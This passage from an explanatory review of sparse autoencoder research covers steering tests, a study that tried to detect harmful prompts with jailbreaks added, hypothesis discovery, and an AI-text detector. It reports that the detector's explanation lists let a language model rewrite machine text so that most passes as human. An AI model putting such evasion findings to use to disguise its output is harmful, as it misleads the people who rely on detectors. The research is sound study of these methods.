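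In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent ranked most important based on the texts barely changed this probability, but switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, predictions from the texts got the direction of such changes right 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the slope of the output, which takes one extra calculation per prompt.

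Jørgensen and Hansen found, in contrast, that latents chosen by their activity alone steered nearly as well as those also filtered for their effect on the output. Their task was less demanding, since it required only that a topic appear when they steered strongly with its latent, whereas Guo and colleagues predicted whether a particular answer would become more or less likely.

### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

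Smith and colleagues had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether the method was useful for a task that other people cared about. They chose the task of detecting users who ask a model for help with something harmful. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training) to some of the harmful prompts. They turned other prompts into harmless ones that only looked dangerous, for example by asking how many words a harmful request contained.

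They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data. They had hoped that a classifier with a few latents would not rely on accidental differences between the data sets and so would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions was also worse than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some of the relevant information.

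The researchers could not tell whether the dictionary had missed the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such single concept, in which case the probe was combining many others. Either way, they took the result as evidence against using latents to detect harmful intent. Because of this result and those on probing, steering and removing knowledge, they gave research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They thought the field had probably invested too much in the method, but kept it as one tool among others.

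The negative results are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this project and the study of 113 tasks. AxBench came from a separate group. Some researchers thought the reaction went too far. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga calls it an overcorrection but admits that the method had not helped at all in their own research.

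Smith and colleagues had one success with the latents, which they used to quickly discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have classified the prompts correctly by their formatting rather than their harmfulness, so they removed the differences before comparing the methods.

### Finding concepts nobody asked for

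In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of success. They argue that the failures all come from tasks where someone names a concept in advance, such as "harmful intent" or "basketball player". For such tasks, a researcher can collect examples and train a probe, or ask a language model. A latent starts at a disadvantage because the autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. They think sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example when asking what makes people click on a headline.

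Movva and others used them in this way in 2025. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a vector that summarises its content, and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings.
2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model label the selected latents. Each label becomes a hypothesis.

One hypothesis was that news headlines mentioning surprise or shock tend to get more engagement. Another was that restaurant reviews mentioning food safety tend to give lower ratings. Peng and colleagues report that the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, short word sequences, prompting a language model, or using the embeddings without an autoencoder. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

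Faults in a latent do less harm when it is used only to generate hypotheses. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 headlines express surprise but the latent responds to only 100 of them. It misses half the cases as a detector, but it can still point researchers to surprise as something that may be related to clicks. They can then have people or a language model mark every headline that expresses surprise, and compare the clicks on those headlines with the clicks on the rest, without using the latent again. If the latent's label was wrong, the relationship will probably disappear. The final comparison should use new headlines, because among thousands of latents some will match the clicks by chance. Even then, the result would not show that adding surprise to a headline brings more readers.

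The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains much of the evidence, but two results from Kantamneni and colleagues fit it poorly. In a data set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, they noticed from a punctuation latent that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop. In a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, they suspected from another latent that some labels were wrong, and the majority vote of three language models later differed from the labels for 25% of a sample. Nobody had named either problem in advance, yet ordinary logistic regression also revealed both when applied to the right texts.

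Researchers did find these problems first through latents, whose labels were ready to read, so latents may save time even where they are not necessary. Latents can also provide several separate clues, while a single probe gives one overall direction. Whether this is a large advantage depends on how much work someone puts into the alternative, as it did with the classifiers. Peng and colleagues do not claim that latents are useless for known concepts, and they accept that some researchers consider tasks involving known concepts more important.

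### A lasso over latents

Dugan and colleagues combined discovery with a short linear model to detect AI-written text. Teachers and conference organisers use software to flag text that AI may have written, and people whose writing is flagged have reason to ask why. The best detectors are neural networks whose decisions come without explanations, while readable detectors based on grammar and punctuation are much less accurate.

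Their detector passes a document through Gemma 2 2B, records each latent's highest activity at four layers, and keeps only latents whose labels predict their activity with a correlation of at least 0.7. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then selects from these latents and assigns them weights. To explain a verdict, the detector lists the latents that contributed most, with their labels.

They tried three sources of latents: the existing dictionaries for Gemma, the same dictionaries after further training on the detection texts, and dictionaries for a copy of Gemma they fine-tuned as a detector. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for texts like those in training and for two collections from other sources.

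| Detector | Similar texts | COLING test | RAID test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, no explanation | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Grammar and punctuation | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Latents, existing dictionaries | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Latents, further-trained dictionaries | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Latents of the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

The further-trained dictionaries outperformed the opaque detector on both unfamiliar collections but did worse on familiar texts. This result is better for latents than the earlier probing studies would suggest, but it comes from one task and one family of models. On the COLING test, the fine-tuned detector's latents score about as poorly as the detector itself. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a classifier built on latents can be useful without showing what the original model computes.

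To check the explanations, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove one labelled property at a time. They compared the change in the detector's output with that property's weight in the explanation. The correlation was about 0.8 for academic peer reviews and between 0.41 and 0.62 for the more varied COLING texts. They then gave the language model the full list of reasons and asked it to make AI-written documents look human. After three rounds, 60% to 100% of the documents passed as human, compared with at most 8.7% after a plain request to sound more human. The lists appear to contain most of what the detectors rely on, so they would also help people evade detection.

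These tests used a language model as the reader, not a teacher or an accused student. The L1 penalty can also drop one of two near-duplicate latents, as it does with predictors, so a property missing from the list may still distinguish human writing from machine writing.

The lists were most revealing for peer reviews, where every trained detector was almost perfect. One of the strongest signs of GPT-4o was a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in 54,293 of its reviews and in 11 written by people. Other signs were the word "potential" and requests for clarification, while human reviewers more often began sentences with "I" and used "seems" to give an opinion. Kantamneni and colleagues had recommended removing formatting clues. Dugan and colleagues reply that a consistent quirk of machine-written text may be fair evidence, and that the people who run a detector should decide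 whether to keep each clue. They can use the list to see that a detector relies on colons, and remove that latent if they object.
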